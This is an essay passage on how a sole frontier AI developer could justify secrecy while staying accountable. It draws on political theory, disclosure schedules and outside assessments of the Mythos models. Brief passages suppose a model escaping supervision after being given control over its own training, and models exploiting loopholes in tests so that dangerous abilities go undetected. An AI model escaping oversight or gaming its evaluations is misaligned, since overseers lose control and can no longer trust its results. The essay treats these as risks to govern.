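Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If all careless developers and 90% of careful ones would refuse to publish a full test log, a refusal should raise her estimate that this developer is careless only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the developer refuses to let an independent reviewer read the log in a secure room, and that 80% of careless developers but only 10% of careful ones would do the same. Her estimate should then rise from 50% to 89%. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption is therefore reasonable when a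 developer refuses every safe form of access, but not when it only withholds a dangerous document from the public.

They accept that openness sometimes does harm, for instance when negotiators take extreme positions because they know the public is watching. But they argue that further public discussion can correct the harms of too much transparency, while there is no democratic remedy for secret action by officials who do not answer to the public. This may be true of trade negotiations, but public discussion could not undo the theft of model weights.

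The exception for bad alternatives is also easy to abuse. A sole developer could always argue that people should support it even if it breaks its own rules, because the alternative to its monopoly is an uncontrolled race. Outsiders would need information to judge that argument too.

### Thompson and the debate about secrecy itself

Democracies need some secrets, but citizens cannot hold officials responsible for policies they know nothing about. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep the content of a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is itself open to public debate. For example, a town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without revealing where those cars will be parked.

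This rule forbids deep secrets, which are secrets whose existence outsiders do not suspect. It would allow the sole developer to withhold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses if the developer had published a policy of withholding them and people had been able to argue about that policy.

Immanuel Kant proposed a less demanding test, under which a principle of action must be able to survive being made public. A policy of hiding attack methods until engineers have fixed the weakness would probably pass, but a policy of hiding embarrassing results would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test is hypothetical and applies only to the principle, so it may leave room for actual secrecy. It also cites the philosopher David Luban, who thinks that real publicity is the best way to make officials choose principles that could survive it. Managers who apply Kant's test privately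 are judging their own principles, which is a good reason to prefer Thompson's test.

The main difficulty with Thompson's rule is that the public may not know enough to debate secrecy well. Suppose the developer proposes to keep all elicitation techniques secret for two years. Citizens cannot tell whether two years is reasonable without knowing how quickly others rediscover such techniques, and the developer has the best evidence about that. It could help by publishing old cases that no longer need to be secret, with the dates when others found the same technique.

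A debate about the rules also does not show how officials apply them. The public might approve a sensible rule about unrepaired weaknesses, and a manager might then use it to hide the minutes of an embarrassing meeting. Someone who can read the withheld documents has to check for this.

Thompson wrote about democracies, but the sole developer would have no parliament of its own. It could publish draft rules and answer comments from people anywhere in the world, though commenting gives people much less influence than voting.

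Others might find his rule too strict. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's argument, starts from the idea that political authority does not depend on the content of each decision. A driver should obey a legitimate traffic law even if she thinks it foolish. Even if this meant she did not need to know what officials have decided, she would still need to know that they have authority and are staying within its limits, which is difficult if both their decisions and their rules are secret.

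### What outsiders could tell about the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so most people could not test the company's claim of a leap in hacking ability. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained about this. The sceptic thought the claims sounded overhyped and asked under what conditions the model had found flaws and how much people had helped it.

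Two months later the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real.

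It also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. They had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

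Epoch AI's review depended on outsiders who had used Mythos Preview. One was the British government's AI Security Institute, which called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site Digit. It reported that Mythos Preview had completed one difficult simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed. Epoch AI could not include this result because the institute had not published the average number of steps completed.

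In November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined Anthropic's published safety report on a later model, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic sets a lower threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. The company judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed.

Anthropic asked expert teams to work on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original its ideas were.

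Mowshowitz thought such a modest improvement probably had not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have crossed it. He expects somebody will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, and doubts this kind of test would reveal the change in advance. One remedy, proposed in the LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, is to add warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model removes.

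Mowshowitz's agreement is limited evidence, because he worked from Anthropic's own figures and so could catch a bad inference but not a false result. He was in a stronger position to dispute Anthropic's judgment that the model had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomy. He rejected that judgment partly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Buchanan and Keohane want this kind of contestation, in which a critic compares a published rule with independent evidence and publicly disagrees.

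Neither assessment would have been possible if the developer had kept everything secret. Epoch AI and Mowshowitz would not have known that the model existed or which version the testers had used. They would have had no scores, and Mowshowitz would have had no published threshold to compare them with. The organisations that tried the model could not have described their experience, as curl's maintainers did.

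Epoch AI used rival models for comparison, and even an open monopoly could not supply those. The monopoly could partly make up for this by letting outsiders run the same public tests on every model it trained.

### Disclosure after thirty years

Secrecy seems easier to accept if it will end. Since 1983, EU law has required EU institutions to open their historical archives to the public after 30 years, with some exceptions. They must review classified documents by the twenty-fifth year to decide whether to declassify them.

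Late disclosure can correct the historical record, support claims for compensation and show lawmakers how officials misused secrecy. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic programme injected 18 patients with plutonium without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission advised keeping such experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A newspaper reporter identified some of the patients in 1993, and President Clinton apologised two years later, after most of the patients had died.

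The prospect of disclosure may make officials behave better, but it is a weak deterrent when they expect to be retired or dead before anyone reads the file. Managers can also destroy or rewrite documents before then, although a cryptographic commitment would make later changes detectable.

If the sole developer trained a new model every six months, it would train sixty more in the thirty years before the public could read the test report on the first. A shorter schedule would be more useful. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. An AI developer could publish the outcome of a decision at once, the reasons within weeks, and the technical details after engineers had fixed any weakness those details revealed.

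Even a short delay in publishing minutes is too long if the decision cannot be reversed. Voters who learn a year later that a central bank made a mistake can demand a different policy, and the bank can change its interest rate. But an AI developer that releases dangerous model weights can never recall them. If it gives a model control over its own training and the model escapes supervision, there may be nobody with the power to act on the minutes by the time they are published.

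The developer would therefore have to give its reasons before releasing a model's weights, connecting a model to essential services or letting a model direct its successor's training. Its charter could require it to publish a safety case 60 days in advance. The charter would need an emergency exception, since delay could also cause irreversible harm, but an independent body should have to approve each use of the exception.

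It will not always be clear which decision is irreversible. A developer may give a model slightly more responsibility every week, and no single change may seem important enough to announce. After a year, the staff might be unable to do their work without the model. The charter could require a public review whenever the model's total responsibilities exceed a set limit, even if each addition was small.

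### Three developers

Suppose three developers each find that their new model can break into well-defended systems. Their managers all keep using the models internally but tell the public different things.

A developer might publish only a summary, saying that it has tested its model for cyber risks and considers its safeguards adequate. An outsider can reasonably believe that the model exists and that the developer is willing to make this claim publicly. She has almost no reason to believe that the safeguards work, because a careful developer and a careless one would publish nearly the same summary. If the summary admitted a serious fault, she would have more reason to believe it, since developers seldom gain by inventing faults. She has no proof that the model is unsafe, but if the developer refuses to let any independent person read the full report, Buchanan and Keohane's presumption applies,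 and she can fairly withhold her support.

Another developer lets in three cleared reviewers. Two conclude that the safeguards are adequate, the third disagrees, and all three state that the developer withheld one log. The outsider has good reason to believe that the tests took place and that competent people disagree about them. How much more she should believe depends on the reviewers' access, skill, independence and record. Approval from reviewers who have never criticised anything is very weak evidence.

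She still cannot tell which reviewer is right, or point out anything all three have missed. The reviewers also have no special authority on whether, say, faster medical research justifies a small chance of disaster. That is a moral and political question, and people need to know roughly what the risk and benefit are before they can argue about it.

The third developer publishes its secrecy rules, a register of withheld documents and its safety cases. The register lists fourteen documents about the hacking tests. The developer is withholding three of them until engineers repair the weaknesses described in them. In the safety case, the developer argues that the model could not do serious damage even if it escaped, partly because hospitals have already installed a certain software update. A hospital engineer who reads this knows that her own hospital has not installed the update.

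Kokotajlo favours a similar compromise. In a note to his AI Futures Project essay, he argues that publishing the arguments in a safety case would do little to speed up rivals, and that project leaders will tend to exaggerate the harm from disclosure. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions.

An outsider can reasonably believe she knows this developer's rules and reasoning. She can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it cites, but she cannot tell whether that evidence is true. The developer may have invented a test result or left a fifteenth document off the register, and a safety case built on false results can be as well argued as an honest one.

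The last two arrangements would be much stronger together, because cleared reviewers could check the evidence while the public checked the reasoning. If the reviewers confirmed the test results and the developer answered the hospital engineer's objection, an outsider could justifiably believe that the safeguards had withstood the tests described, but she would still have no guarantee that the model was safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. Even an honest developer with excellent reviewers could miss them.
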